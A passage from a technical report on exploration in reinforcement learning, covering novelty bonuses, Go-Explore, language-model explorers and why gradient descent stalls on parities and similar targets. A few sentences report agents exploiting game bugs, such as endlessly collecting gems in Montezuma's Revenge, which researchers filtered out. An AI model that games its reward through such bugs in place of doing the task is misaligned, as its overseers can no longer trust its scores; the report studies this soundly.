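| Agent | Montezuma's Revenge | Pitfall |
|---|---|---|
| A3C, no bonus | 0.06 | −9 |
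| A3C with pseudo-counts | 143 | −156 |
| PPO, no bonus | 2,497 | 0 |
| PPO with surprise | 400 | 0 |
| PPO with RND | 8,152 | −3 |
| Average human | 4,753 | 6,464 |

Pseudo-counts worked much better with DQN than with A3C on Montezuma's Revenge. After 50 million frames, the DQN agent had visited 15 rooms with the bonus and two without it. With the bonus, its average score reached 3,439 after 100 million frames. PPO with RND often found 22 of the 24 rooms and occasionally finished the level.

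None of the bonuses produced a positive average score on Pitfall, and the A3C agent lost far more points with a bonus than without. This is probably because the bonus got the agent moving, so it hit more hazards without finding enough treasure to make up for them. The bonus was also small compared with the penalties. A completely new screen could add at most 0.1, but a step that lost several points counted as −1 however unfamiliar the screen was, because training clipped each step's total reward to between −1 and 1.

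### Comparing the bonus with novelty search

| | Novelty search | Novelty bonus |
|---|---|---|
| What can be novel | A whole run, often described by where it ended | Each state along the way |
| What the search keeps | A population of networks and an archive of behaviours | One changing policy and a record of which states are familiar |
| Role of the task reward | Recognising a solution | Part of the total that the agent maximises |

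Because the bonus is added to the task reward, the penalty for moving away from the goal remains, which matters most under deception. An agent with a bonus moves away only while the bonus exceeds the reward it loses by doing so, whereas novelty search never penalizes such moves. The problem gets worse as the bonus fades, because the penalties stay the same size. Novelty search avoids this because it compares candidates with one another, so one of them is always the most novel, even when all of them are fairly familiar.

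An agent with a single policy can also lose the ability to return to places it has already reached. The visit counts record that it reached a distant room, but they don't preserve the policy that got it there. Once the bonus along the route has faded, later training can overwrite that policy, a failure known as detachment. A population can keep some networks that still reach the room while others try something else, although novelty search also discards old networks eventually.

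Rewarding states instead of whole runs gives the agent feedback at every step, which is useful for gradient-based learning, and nobody has to choose a behaviour characterisation. However, the density model or the prediction network still determines which screens count as similar. The designer also has to decide what happens to future bonuses when the agent dies. If they stop, a dangerous jump toward a new room becomes less attractive. In one test of pseudo-counts with A3C on Montezuma's Revenge, the average score rose from 143 to 1,127 when losing a life no longer ended the episode.

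Burda and colleagues came closest to novelty search when they removed the task reward entirely. They let future bonuses count past the end of a game, and the agent consistently found more than half the rooms in Montezuma's Revenge. In the best setting, one run found 21 rooms, and four of the five runs reached a score of 6,700 at some point. The agent was not rewarded for points, but it earned them by collecting the keys it needed to open doors to new rooms. Its scores were not consistently high because collecting the same objects again was no longer novel, a weakness novelty search shares.

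The reward in Montezuma's Revenge can also be deceptive. The first level has six doors but only four keys, and each key works only once. The last room is behind two locked doors, so the player must save two keys by leaving two easier doors shut, even though opening them would earn points immediately. The RND agent only rarely found this strategy. Burda and colleagues concluded that the bonus for saving keys was too small to make up for the lost reward. Removing the reward might not fix this, because the easier doors can also lead to new rooms, and a novelty bonus would then favour opening them too.

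### Rewarding noise and danger

A bonus for prediction error can attract an agent to anything random. The usual thought experiment is a television showing static, which stays unpredictable however long the agent watches. Burda and colleagues saw a version of this in Montezuma's Revenge. They tested with sticky actions, where the game sometimes repeats the previous action instead of carrying out the new one. This means an agent at the edge of a room can't predict whether its next step will take it into the next room. The agent with the prediction-error bonus ended up moving back and forth between two rooms, and it scored less than a sixth as much as the agent with no bonus.

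RND avoids this problem because the current screen fully determines the correct answer. It can still reward unhelpful behaviour. Once the RND agent had collected the rewards it could reliably get, it often kept jumping back and forth over a moving skull. Burda and colleagues suggest that such dangerous moments stay unfamiliar because they are hard to reach.

*Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) names two more weaknesses of RND: it depends on how the random network is set up, and its bonus disappears as the second network learns to generalise.

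### Does the bonus help beyond one game?

Studies of new bonuses often also changed the learning algorithm or the amount of training, so it was hard to tell what had caused an improvement. In *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment*, Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2021) tested every bonus with the same learning algorithm, Rainbow, an improved version of DQN. They trained for 200 million frames and averaged the results of five runs.

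On Montezuma's Revenge, RND and two older pseudo-count methods all scored close to 5,000, far above ε-greedy, while ICM was only slightly better than having no bonus. On the other six hard games, the bonuses gave no visible advantage over ε-greedy, which did significantly better than all of them on Gravitar. Across 60 games, methods that did well on Montezuma's Revenge tended to do worse overall.

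The researchers had tuned the bonuses on Montezuma's Revenge, which could have made them too strong for other games. But tuning two of the bonuses on five easier games led to the same conclusion. Training for a billion frames didn't help on the hard games either, except for RND on Montezuma's Revenge. Only NoisyNets, which adds adjustable noise to a network's weights and uses no bonus, had a clear advantage across all the games.

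These results show that a bonus's success on Montezuma's Revenge is weak evidence of how it will do on other games, including those with rare rewards. They don't show that bonuses are useless. Taïga and colleagues tested RND without the other techniques that had contributed to its original score, as they acknowledged in an earlier version of the study, *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019). Rainbow also replays surprising experiences more often, which may already provide some of what a bonus offers.

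Evolution strategies got trapped on Seaquest. On the same game, Rainbow averaged 4,916 after 50 million frames with ε-greedy, 19,228 with one pseudo-count bonus, and 3,708 with another that used a different density model. If the first bonus helped the agent escape a trap, the benefit depended heavily on which screens the density model treated as similar.

On Pitfall, every method's average after 50 million frames was between −14 and −3.

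### Novelty that returns in every episode

DeepMind's Never Give Up agent, or NGU, addresses fading by measuring novelty on two timescales. Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020), in *Agent57*, give its bonus as

i = i_episodic × min(max(α, 1), 5).

The episodic part compares each screen with a memory of the current episode, which starts empty each episode. The multiplier α comes from RND and falls as a screen becomes familiar across all of training, but it never reduces the bonus below the episodic part. In the corridor example, if the episodic bonus for one walk were 1, it would still be 1 on the 10,000th walk and would still outweigh the hazard's penalty of 0.3.

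A bonus that never runs out can distract an agent from its task. Badia and colleagues demonstrate this with a room of 15 by 15 squares, empty except for a coin. Stepping on the coin earns 1 point and ends the episode, which otherwise lasts up to 200 steps. If each new square earned a bonus of 0.02, a tour that avoided the coin could earn about 4. Ignoring the coin could therefore earn the agent more total reward than going straight to it.

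NGU therefore trains 32 policies with different values of β, from zero upward. Policies with a high β explore, while the policy with β = 0 pursues only the game's score. All of them learn from a shared store of past play. This can help with deceptive objectives. An exploring policy can cross a stretch that loses points and find treasure, and the score-seeking policy can then learn the route from that stored play without having to sacrifice points on its own exploration.

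Agent57 improves on NGU by using separate networks to estimate future task reward and future bonus, which made learning much more reliable in the coin room. It also chooses which of the 32 policies plays each episode, favouring those that have recently scored well. On a deceptive game, this could give the exploring policies too few episodes, since their early scores are likely to be worse. During training, however, the agent makes half of these choices at random, so each policy should still play at least one episode in 64 on average.

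Agent57 was the first agent to beat a standard human benchmark on all 57 games in a widely used set, including Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall. So gradient-based learning with a form of novelty bonus can succeed on a game with misleading rewards. But the bonus was only part of the system. NGU alone beat the benchmark on 51 games, while an agent that had no novelty bonus but could choose how far ahead to plan beat it on 54.

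Agent57 also needed a lot of experience. It passed the human benchmark on 51 games within 5 billion frames, but the last game, Skiing, took 78 billion, or about 41 years of play at 60 frames a second. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) presents a successor, MEME, that cut the number of frames needed roughly 200-fold.

### Recent work

Some researchers have continued to improve the bonus itself. *Flipping Coins to Estimate Pseudocounts for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a way to estimate visit counts without a density model. Each time the agent visits a state, the method draws a random label of +1 or −1, and a network learns the average label for that state. After N visits, the square of that average has an expected value of 1/N, so a smaller square indicates more visits.

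*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) rewards the agent for learning progress, meaning how much its predictions improve, rather than for the size of its prediction errors. Static on a television gives no reward because the agent's predictions of it never get better. The method began scoring on Montezuma's Revenge within 20 million steps, while RND needed 50 million. NGU never scored in 50 million steps in the same comparison, though that is a very short run for a method designed to use billions of frames.

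Progress on Pitfall has been less clear. *Value Bonuses using Ensemble Errors for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares a new bonus with several older ones on six games and reports that RND, by then more than seven years old, still did slightly better than the new bonus on Pitfall.

Other researchers separate exploration from maximising the task reward. *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026) explores with a tree search that heads for uncertain states, and trains the policy in a separate stage. Its tests include Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall. In Montezuma's Revenge, the researchers had to add a rule to stop the search from exploiting a newly discovered bug.

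*TopoExplore* (2026) compares PPO plus RND and PPO plus ICM with methods that keep an archive of game states. For Montezuma's Revenge, the archive sorts states by level, room, position and the number of keys the player holds. It therefore stores a player who has saved two keys separately from one in the same position who has spent them. The archive thus keeps the state needed for the last two doors, but only because the designers knew to track keys.

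## Why does it help to remember promising states and return to them?

Because a novelty bonus fades, an agent can lose its way back to a place that was still worth exploring from, a failure called detachment. An archive avoids this by storing the place and a way to return to it. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019) used this idea in *Go-Explore*, an algorithm that scored almost four times the previous best on Montezuma's Revenge. The group, which included Lehman and Stanley, suspected that novelty bonuses fail mainly because of detachment and a second problem they named derailment.

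### Detachment

Suppose two corridors, west and east, lead from one starting point, and each has 100 positions. The bonus for a position is again 0.05/√N. The agent learns to walk halfway down the west corridor, and after 400 walks the bonus for each of those 50 positions is only 0.0025. Then a few random actions take it east, where it has not visited any positions. It explores that corridor to the end, and the new training overwrites what it had learned about the west.

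The far half of the west corridor still holds a bonus of 2.5. To collect it, the agent would have to cross 50 positions whose bonuses now total 0.125, and it has no record of what lies beyond them. If it stepped back and forth at random, it would need about 12,500 steps on average to reach the unexplored half, compared with 50 if it had remembered the way.

Ecoffet and colleagues argue that restoring the bonus over time would not solve this, because the agent could keep using up the bonus in the same places and abandoning them. That outcome is possible but not inevitable, since Agent57 succeeded on both games with a bonus that partly returns in every episode.

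### Derailment

Derailment happens when an agent's random exploratory actions stop it from getting back to a state it has already found. If a route needs 100 exact actions and the agent has a 5% chance of a wrong random action at each step, it completes the route only 0.6% of the time. Cutting the chance to 1% raises the success rate to 37%, but the agent then takes only about one random action per 100 steps, so it hardly explores after it arrives.

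Ideally, a policy would be confident in familiar places and uncertain in new ones, so it would explore only where exploring is useful. But neural networks are often confident about inputs unlike any they trained on.

Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020), in *First return, then explore*, looked for derailment in a simulated robot arm that earned reward only for putting an object on a particular shelf. PPO with a novelty bonus never succeeded in two billion frames. In all 20 runs they analysed, the arm discovered how to close both grippers around the object. But in 18 of them it did this at most a tenth as often as it touched the object with one gripper, even though grasping often carried one of the highest bonuses. This fits derailment, but it could also mean that grasping is hard to learn from a few successes. Go-Explore found a successful sequence of actions in every run within 20 million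 frames.

### How Go-Explore works

Go-Explore groups similar states into cells. In the simplest version, it shrinks each screen to 11 by 8 grey dots, and screens that look the same at that size share a cell. The archive begins with the starting state, and the algorithm then repeats four steps:

1. Choose a cell from the archive.
2. Return to the state stored for that cell, without exploring on the way. The quickest method is to restore a saved state of the game's simulator.
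3. Explore from there with 100 random actions, each with a 95% chance of repeating the one before.
4. Update the archive. A state in a new cell goes in whatever its score. A state in a known cell replaces the stored one only if it has a higher score, or the same score by a shorter route.

In the basic version from 2020, the chance of choosing a cell is proportional to 1/√(C + 1), where C counts how many rounds of exploration have visited it. A cell with a count of 3 is five times as likely to be chosen as one with a count of 99. This rule resembles a count-based bonus, but it determines where each attempt starts, so the agent doesn't need a trail of bonuses to lead it there. The midpoint of the west corridor would remain available as a starting point however long the search spent in the east.

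Saving progress greatly reduces the number of attempts a search needs when a route has many difficult parts. Suppose there are ten obstacles in a row, and a burst of random actions gets past each one with probability 1/100. A search that learned nothing and always started from the beginning would pass all ten about once in 10^20 attempts. If it saved its state after each obstacle and started each attempt from the beginning or a saved state, chosen at random, it would need about 5,500 attempts.

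None of this uses a neural network. The result is a list of actions that works only if the game behaves exactly the same way every time, so a second phase trains a network that can cope with random variation. This phase uses a method Tim Salimans and Richard Chen published in 2018. The network starts near the end of the stored route and practises until it scores at least as well as the route did. Training then moves the starting point slightly earlier and repeats the process until the network can play from the beginning.

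The stored route therefore provides the series of increasingly difficult tasks that Lehman and Stanley said designers could not write without knowing the stepping stones. The method succeeded in only 40% of attempts with a single route from Montezuma's Revenge, but in all five attempts with ten routes.

### Scores on the two games

The table gives mean scores from Ecoffet and colleagues (2019, 2020). Cells with game knowledge record the player's room and position and, in Montezuma's Revenge, also the level and the keys held.

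| Player | Montezuma's Revenge | Pitfall |
|---|---|---|
| Best earlier algorithm | 11,618 | 0 |
| Average human | 4,753 | 6,464 |
| Go-Explore 2019, shrunken screens | 43,763 | No reward found |
| Go-Explore 2019, game knowledge | 666,474 | 59,494 |
| Go-Explore 2020, shrunken screens | 43,791 | 6,954 |
| Go-Explore 2020, game knowledge | 1,731,645 | 102,571 |
| Go-Explore 2020, game knowledge, trained return policy | 97,728 | 20,093 |

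Human experts average 34,900 on Montezuma's Revenge, and the human record is about 1.2 million. The highest possible score on Pitfall is 112,000.

The 2019 version failed on Pitfall when it had no game knowledge, because many of the game's screens look almost identical but require different actions. Shrinking the screens put these similar screens in the same cells, and the search stopped finding new rooms after about 22 of the 255. The 2020 version adjusts the amount of shrinking as it runs, which was enough to pass the average human score.

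The 2019 result on Montezuma's Revenge, nominally without game knowledge, did use a little to filter the routes used for training. In 51 of the 57 runs that finished the first level, the highest-scoring route exploited a bug that let the player collect gems in the treasure room indefinitely. The researchers used the level each route had reached to identify these routes and remove them before training the network.

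Agent57, which has no archive of states to return to, scored 18,756 on Pitfall, well above the 6,954 that Go-Explore scored without game knowledge. It scored only 9,352 on Montezuma's Revenge. Agent57's tests were easier because they did not use sticky actions. Still, its Pitfall result suggests that an agent can get past the game's misleading penalties without an archive.

### Keeping states that score badly

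Each of the 32 treasures in Pitfall is worth 2,000 to 5,000 points, but an agent that has lost 50 points reaching a new room and hasn't found a treasure yet has a lower score than one that never moved. Go-Explore assigns the two states to different cells, so the higher-scoring state doesn't replace the lower-scoring one, which remains available as a stepping stone.

MAP-Elites protects unusual solutions in the same way, and Go-Explore is based on it. MAP-Elites alters a stored solution and runs it again from the start, while Go-Explore continues from where a stored route ended.

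This protection applies only between cells. Within a cell, the search keeps the state with the higher score, so a deceptive reward can still make it discard a more promising one. If cells in Montezuma's Revenge recorded only position, a player who had spent keys for points would replace one who had saved them for the last two doors.

A search can still get stuck when its archive is full. In Pitfall, the 2019 search used game knowledge and visited all 255 rooms, but its best routes averaged about 70,000 points. Ecoffet and colleagues describe this as a local optimum, because exploring from the stored routes no longer led to higher scores.

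### Objections and replies

Outside a simulator, an agent usually can't jump back to a saved state. Ecoffet and colleagues reply that most reinforcement learning for robots already takes place in simulators, because practising on real machines is slow and can damage them. They add that UCT, a standard planning method, scores zero on Montezuma's Revenge even though it can plan inside the simulator. Access to saved states alone therefore doesn't explain Go-Explore's success.

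The 2020 version with a trained return policy is a stronger reply. It trains a network to follow a stored route one cell at a time, with a reward for each cell reached. If the agent takes too long to reach the next cell, its actions gradually become more random. The network can also explore by aiming for a neighbouring cell or any other cell in the archive. Exploring this way found more than four times as many new cells as taking random actions.

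This version never restores a saved state, and it faces random variation throughout training. It still beat the average human and all earlier algorithms in the comparison, though it scored far less than the version that restores states. Remembering promising states and returning to them can therefore work without restoring saved states, but Ecoffet and colleagues tested this on only two games and only with cells defined using knowledge of the game.

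Restoring saved states can also lead a search to prefer a route that worked only by luck. Suppose a robot has to cross a busy highway, with a bridge some distance away. If the search saves the robot's position after every lucky step, it will eventually find a way through the traffic. That route is shorter, so it replaces the bridge route in the archive, but no policy could follow it safely when the traffic changed. A robot that had to return to saved states by its own actions would face new traffic each time and would be more likely to learn to use the bridge. The researchers proposed this remedy but did not test it on such a problem.

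Another objection is that the cells contain knowledge of the task. The shrunken screens partly answer this, since they were enough to beat earlier algorithms on both Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall by 2020. But game knowledge raised the score about 40-fold on Montezuma's Revenge and 15-fold on Pitfall. The robot experiment also used hand-designed cells, which recorded the gripper's position, whether it was holding the object, and how far the doors and latches had moved. The novelty bonus in that experiment used the same cells, so the cells can't explain why Go-Explore did better, but they may have been necessary for its success. The objection therefore remains largely unanswered, as it did for the behaviour characterisations in novelty search.

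Critics also questioned how much random variation the tests included. In the blog post that first announced Go-Explore, the only variation was a delay of up to 30 actions at the start of each game. The 2019 paper added sticky actions, which vary the whole game, and this answers the objection about testing. However, most rival algorithms also had to handle random variation during training, while Go-Explore explored in a fully predictable game. *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore* (2020) describes this exploration phase as essentially a biased random tree search that takes advantage of determinism. Comparing Go-Explore with those rivals is fair if only the final policy matters, but not if the agent has to learn in an unpredictable world.

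### Letting a language model choose

*Intelligent Go-Explore* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2024) replaced the hand-designed rules with a language model, GPT-4. The model chooses which state to return to, which actions to try there, and which new states are interesting enough to store. Nobody has to specify in advance what makes a state promising, but the method still assumes that the agent can restore stored states.

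One test was the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. The method solved all 100 problems within 150 operations each, faster than ordinary tree search. But each puzzle has at most 1,152 possible sequences of operations, so trying them all would also have worked. The result shows that the model can pick out promising states, but it is weak evidence that the method can escape a trap.

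Text adventure games are a harder test. *Dual-Scale World Models for LLM Agents Towards Hard-Exploration Problems* (Kim and Hwang, 2025) introduced GLoW, which uses a language model to judge states by what earlier runs achieved from them and what might still be possible. In Zork I, for example, the agent might reach a cellar in several runs but die each time fighting a troll because it didn't bring a sword. The cellar has led to few points, but the model can identify it as a bottleneck with more of the game beyond it. GLoW returns there by replaying the stored actions, and compares several attempts to work out which actions helped.

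The table shows average scores on four of the ten games. ReAct is a language-model agent with no archive. XTX, an earlier method related to Go-Explore, trains its own networks. It used 800,000 steps per game, while each of the others used 1,000.

| Game | ReAct | Intelligent Go-Explore | GLoW | XTX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zork I | 48.3 | 44.3 | 73.0 | 103.4 |
| Deephome | 11.0 | 71.3 | 75.0 | 77.7 |
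| Ludicorp | 19.7 | 28.3 | 73.7 | 78.8 |
| Enchanter | 46.7 | 50.0 | 61.7 | 52.0 |

Intelligent Go-Explore did far better than ReAct on Deephome but slightly worse on Zork I, so adding an archive does not always help a language model. GLoW did better than both on all four games. When Kim and Hwang removed the model's assessment of states, GLoW's average score fell from 73.0 to 62.0 on Zork I and from 73.7 to 63.3 on Ludicorp. This suggests that the assessment helps, but they ran each version only three times, and the scores varied widely. The language model's training data may also have included text about these games, which would make promising states easier to recognise.

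GLoW also brings back some dependence on the score, because the model bases its assessment on the five highest-scoring runs. It could overlook a promising route that scored badly from the start, even though the states along it remain in the archive.

*Learning to Explore* (2026) trains a language-model agent to back out of its mistakes, without keeping an archive like Go-Explore's. In an example from OSWorld, a set of computer tasks, the agent tries an action at the fifth step, recognises at the sixth that it led to the wrong place and goes back, then uses what it learned to choose the right action at the seventh. This works only for actions the agent can undo, such as opening a menu, and not for ones like sending an email.

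## Does gradient descent on a fixed loss get stranded or misled?

Gradient descent could get stranded on a flat stretch of the loss or misled by a slope toward a poor solution. Researchers have found both problems in networks simple enough to analyse. The evidence for flat stretches is stronger, because adding a few units to a network removes many of the misleading slopes but does much less to reduce flatness.

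Most of these results concern stochastic gradient descent, or SGD, which estimates the slope at each step from a small random batch of examples.

### A gradient that hardly depends on the target

A parity function takes a string of bits, written here as +1 and −1, and multiplies the bits in a hidden subset. The learner sees random strings with their labels and has to predict the labels of new ones, which means finding the subset. Any two different parities agree on exactly half of all strings. If the subset has 15 bits, a learner that has found 14 of them and multiplies those is right half the time, the same as guessing, so its loss doesn't show that it is close.

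Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, calculated how much the gradient depends on which parity is the target. Let H be a set of possible targets that are all uncorrelated with one another, and let F_h(w) be the expected loss at weights w when the target is h. They proved that

average over h of ‖∇F_h(w) − average gradient‖² ≤ G(w)²/|H|,

where G(w) is a limit on how strongly the network's output responds to its weights, and |H| is the number of possible targets. Strings of d bits have 2^d parities. For 30 bits that is about 1.07 billion, so the part of the gradient that depends on the target is typically no larger than G/32,768. The random error in a batch's gradient shrinks only with the square root of the batch size. Reducing it to that level could take about a billion examples per step, roughly the number of possible 30-bit strings.

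The bound holds for any architecture. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues tested a network with one hidden layer and ten units per input bit, which is enough to represent every parity. Accuracy after a fixed amount of training fell as the strings got longer, and at around 30 bits the network did no better than chance.

The negative results on learning parities by gradient descent are about ordinary networks, or about gradients with some error in them, and don't rule it out for every network. *Provable limitations of deep learning* (2018) points out that a nearly uninformative average gradient gives a strong reason to expect failure but doesn't prove it, because the right algorithm could reconstruct the parity from gradients on individual examples. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) then showed that SGD can learn parities in polynomial time, given small enough batches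 and carefully constructed starting weights, which are nothing like the random ones people normally use.

The older bounds show that some parity must be hard for any given algorithm, but they don't identify which one. They therefore left open why a single known target, such as the product of all the bits, should be hard in practice. Shoshani and Shamir (2025) partly answered this in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*. They proved that gradient descent with small perturbations fails to learn any fixed parity above some minimal size on networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise.

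### Staircases and leaps

Adding simpler terms to a parity can make it much easier to learn. One example is adding x₁ + x₁x₂ to x₁x₂x₃, where each x is +1 or −1 with equal probability and the learner doesn't know which three of its d inputs matter. The table gives the average label for each value of the next variable, once the learner has taken the earlier ones into account.

| Next variable | Already accounted for | Staircase: average if +1, if −1 | x₁x₂x₃ alone: average if +1, if −1 |
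|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | Nothing | 1, −1 | 0, 0 |
| x₂ | x₁ = 1 | 2, 0 | 0, 0 |
| x₃ | x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1 | 3, 1 | 1, −1 |

In the first function, the network can detect the effect of x₁ immediately. It can't detect the effect of x₂ at first, because the label averages zero whether x₂ is +1 or −1, but it can once it responds to x₁. Learning x₂ then makes the effect of x₃ detectable in the same way. In x₁x₂x₃ alone, the network can't detect the effect of any variable until it has learned the other two.

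Emmanuel Abbe and colleagues introduced such staircase functions in 2021 and showed that a network with specially arranged sparse connections and an unusual training algorithm could learn them. In *The merged-staircase property*, Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022) proved that SGD on an ordinary fully connected two-layer network can learn the three-term function from a number of examples proportional to d, but can't learn x₁x₂x₃ from that many. A method that only reweights a fixed set of features needs on the order of d³ examples to learn either function.

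The general condition is that the terms can be ordered so that each adds at most one new variable. This condition is necessary and nearly sufficient, though some functions with exactly balanced coefficients meet it and still can't be learned this quickly. The proofs assume very wide networks, with weights scaled so that units keep changing what they respond to throughout training.

Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, extended this to functions with bigger jumps. The leap of a function is the largest number of new variables that any term brings in, under the order of terms that makes this number smallest. For x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆x₇, the terms bring in one, two and four new variables, so the leap is 4. Their conjecture is that SGD on an ordinary network needs about

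d^max(leap − 1, 1)

steps, ignoring logarithmic factors. Each step takes work proportional to d, so the total work is about d^max(leap, 2). The effect is large even for a target with six relevant variables. The last column ignores constant factors.

| Target | Leap | Order of steps | With d = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆ | 6 | d⁵ | 10 billion |
| x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆ | 3 | d² | 10,000 |
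| x₁ + x₁x₂ + … + x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆ | 1 | d | 100 |

This is the closest formal counterpart of a missing stepping stone in gradient descent. All three targets contain the six-variable product, and they differ only in whether partial solutions on the way to it lower the loss. The match is imperfect because the necessary intermediate position in the finger trap looks worse than the starting point, while here it looks no better, as with an incomplete block in a royal-road function. A large leap also delays learning rather than ruling it out, though the delay can be long enough to make learning hopeless in practice.

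Abbe and colleagues proved only part of the conjecture. Their upper bounds assume inputs drawn from a bell curve rather than bits, and two-layer networks whose layers train one after the other, with an extra step that stops the weights from growing too large. These bounds mainly cover targets in which each term contains the one before. The matching lower bounds for bits apply to algorithms that receive noisy averages over the data, which is not quite what SGD does.

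Their experiment with ordinary SGD looked as predicted. They trained a network with 300 hidden units on 100 input bits, with a target whose four terms introduced one, four, four and five new variables. The loss fell in separate drops with long flat stretches between them. The network learned the first term in roughly d steps, the next two in roughly d³ each, and the last in roughly d⁴.

The theory also assumes that the number of relevant variables stays small as d grows. *Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks* (2026) gives an example of what can go wrong when it doesn't. Suppose the target contains every variable as its own term, plus the product of half of them. No term adds more than one new variable, so the leap is 1, but learning the product is still essentially learning a parity of d/2 bits. Learning the single-variable terms only shows that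 every input matters, which doesn't help find the half that are in the product.

### Slow progress behind a flat loss

Neural networks can learn parities of a few bits in practice. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, trained 15 kinds of network on strings of 10, 20 or 30 bits, of which two, three or four were relevant. For every combination of settings, at least 5 of 25 runs reached perfect accuracy within 100,000 steps at one or more of four learning rates. The number of steps grew roughly as n^(αk), where n is the length of the string, k is the number of relevant bits and α is a small constant. The scaling got worse on longer strings.

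This is consistent with the earlier bound, which depends on the number of possible targets. There are 19,600 ways to choose three relevant bits out of 50, so the part of the gradient that identifies the target can be as large as G/140. That is small, but far easier to detect than G/32,768.

In most of these networks the error stayed near chance for a long time and then fell abruptly. Barak and colleagues found evidence against the explanation that SGD wanders at random until it happens on the right bits. With one random guess per step among 19,600 possibilities, about 50 runs in a million would succeed on the first step, but they saw no such early successes in a million trials. They also found that the time to success depended mostly on the network's starting weights and very little on which examples it saw.

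They explain this with a single ReLU unit whose weights all start at 1. The gradient for each weight is then a correlation that can be calculated exactly. For 51 bits with four relevant ones, it is about 0.0011 for each relevant bit and 0.00007 for each irrelevant one. The gradient is therefore about 16 times larger for the relevant bits from the first step, but the random error doesn't fall to 0.0011 until the batch has almost 400,000 examples. With smaller batches, the same signal has to accumulate over many steps.

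The weights can keep improving without any visible effect on the loss. In an idealised network that Barak and colleagues analysed, each relevant weight grows at a rate equal to the product of the other relevant weights. If there are four and they start out equal, each doubling takes a quarter as long as the one before, so the first doubling takes three quarters of the total time. They proved that such a network spends nearly all of its training with an error of at least 49%. In ordinary networks, they found that the largest change in any weight since the start of training grew steadily while the loss looked flat, and that this measure distinguished these runs from training on random labels.

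"Plateau" therefore covers two different situations, which an observer can't tell apart from the loss alone. On Needle, a search gets no direction at all. On a sparse parity, the loss curve looks flat, but the slope is real and SGD is following it. A parity of 15 bits out of 30 is somewhere in between, because there may be a slope in exact arithmetic, but it is so slight that sampling error swamps it.

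### Slopes that end in a poor solution

Safran and Shamir (2017), in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, looked for local minima where gradient descent can get stuck with a higher loss than the best solution. They trained one small network to copy another. The target network summed the outputs of k ReLU units, the learner summed the outputs of n, and the inputs were drawn from a normal distribution. They used the exact expected loss, so a shortage of data couldn't cause any failure.

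They proved that when n equals k, the loss has non-global local minima for every k from 6 to 20. To do this, they ran gradient descent until it had almost stopped at a clearly imperfect solution, then used arithmetic with guaranteed precision to show that a true local minimum must be very close by.

Training might rarely reach a trap even if one exists, so they also ran gradient descent from 1,000 random starting points for each pair of k and n up to 20. When the learner had exactly as many units as the network it was copying, many runs ended in poor minima, and the share appeared to rise toward 100% as the networks grew. Giving the learner one extra unit made this much rarer. With two or more extra units, they found no poor minima, though the failure rate for each pair could still be as high as about 0.3%.

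Two spare units is very few for a modern network, so this result is more reassuring than the paper's title suggests. Gradient descent also needed extra connections to copy the Picbreeder skull. But Safran and Shamir didn't prove that the traps disappear, and they tested only small networks on one kind of target.

Where a trap does exist, the gradient does not point out of it. *Gradient Descent as Loss Landscape Navigation* (Vastola, Gershman and Rajan, 2025) shows that gradient descent is the best rule for a learner that plans only a short distance ahead. The researchers calculated the best long-range path on a loss curve with two valleys, much like the example at the beginning of the report. That path climbs out of the poorer valley, so the loss rises before it falls, as in the finger trap. They found it by optimising the whole route over a known curve, which nobody can do for a large network.

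A target can also be very hard to learn when there are no poor local minima. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2026) studies tree tensor networks, in which each node of a tree multiplies and adds up the outputs of the nodes below it. These networks can represent parities. The paper proves that whenever the network can represent the target, every local minimum is global, provided no smaller weights produce the same outputs. Training in very small steps preserves that condition if it holds at the start. Even without it, there is always a path to a lower loss along which the loss never rises.

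They instead found an extremely flat saddle point, where the slope is zero but some direction still leads down. For the parity of n bits, moving a small distance r from this point can lower the loss by at most a constant times r^(n/2 + 1). With 32 bits and r = 0.1, that is a constant times 10^−17, compared with 10^−2 for an ordinary saddle. They checked their two main theorems with a proof assistant, software that verifies each logical step. They did not prove that training passes near this saddle, so its flatness is a likely but unproven explanation for the difficulty. The theorems do show that the absence of traps does not guarantee fast learning.

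### When an easy feature removes the pressure to learn a harder one

Gradient descent tends to fit simple patterns before complicated ones, a tendency researchers call simplicity bias. This helps when the target is a staircase function, because learning the first term makes the second easier to find. But it can also stop learning early if the simple pattern alone brings the loss close to zero.

The usual loss for classification is the cross-entropy. For a label y of +1 or −1 and a network output f, it is log(1 + e^(−yf)), and the strength of an example's pull on the output is

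1/(1 + e^(yf)).

A network that favors neither class has f = 0, so each example pulls with a strength of 0.5. If the network then learns an easy feature that brings yf to 5 on every example, the pull falls to 0.0067, about 75 times weaker. The weaker pull applies to everything the network might still learn from those examples, including a harder feature it hasn't started on.

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation. In the simplest case, one feature is present in every example of a class and another is present in only some. The network learns the common feature first, which slows its learning of the rarer one.

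*Gradient Starvation* (2020) demonstrates the effect with two crescent-shaped groups of points in a plane. When the crescents overlap enough that no straight line separates them, a network with 500 hidden units learns a curved boundary that uses both coordinates. When a slight shift opens a gap of 0.1, just wide enough for a straight line, the network separates the groups by horizontal position alone, and its boundary runs very close to some of the points. Longer training, a different optimiser, a different architecture and several standard techniques against overfitting all failed to produce the curved boundary.

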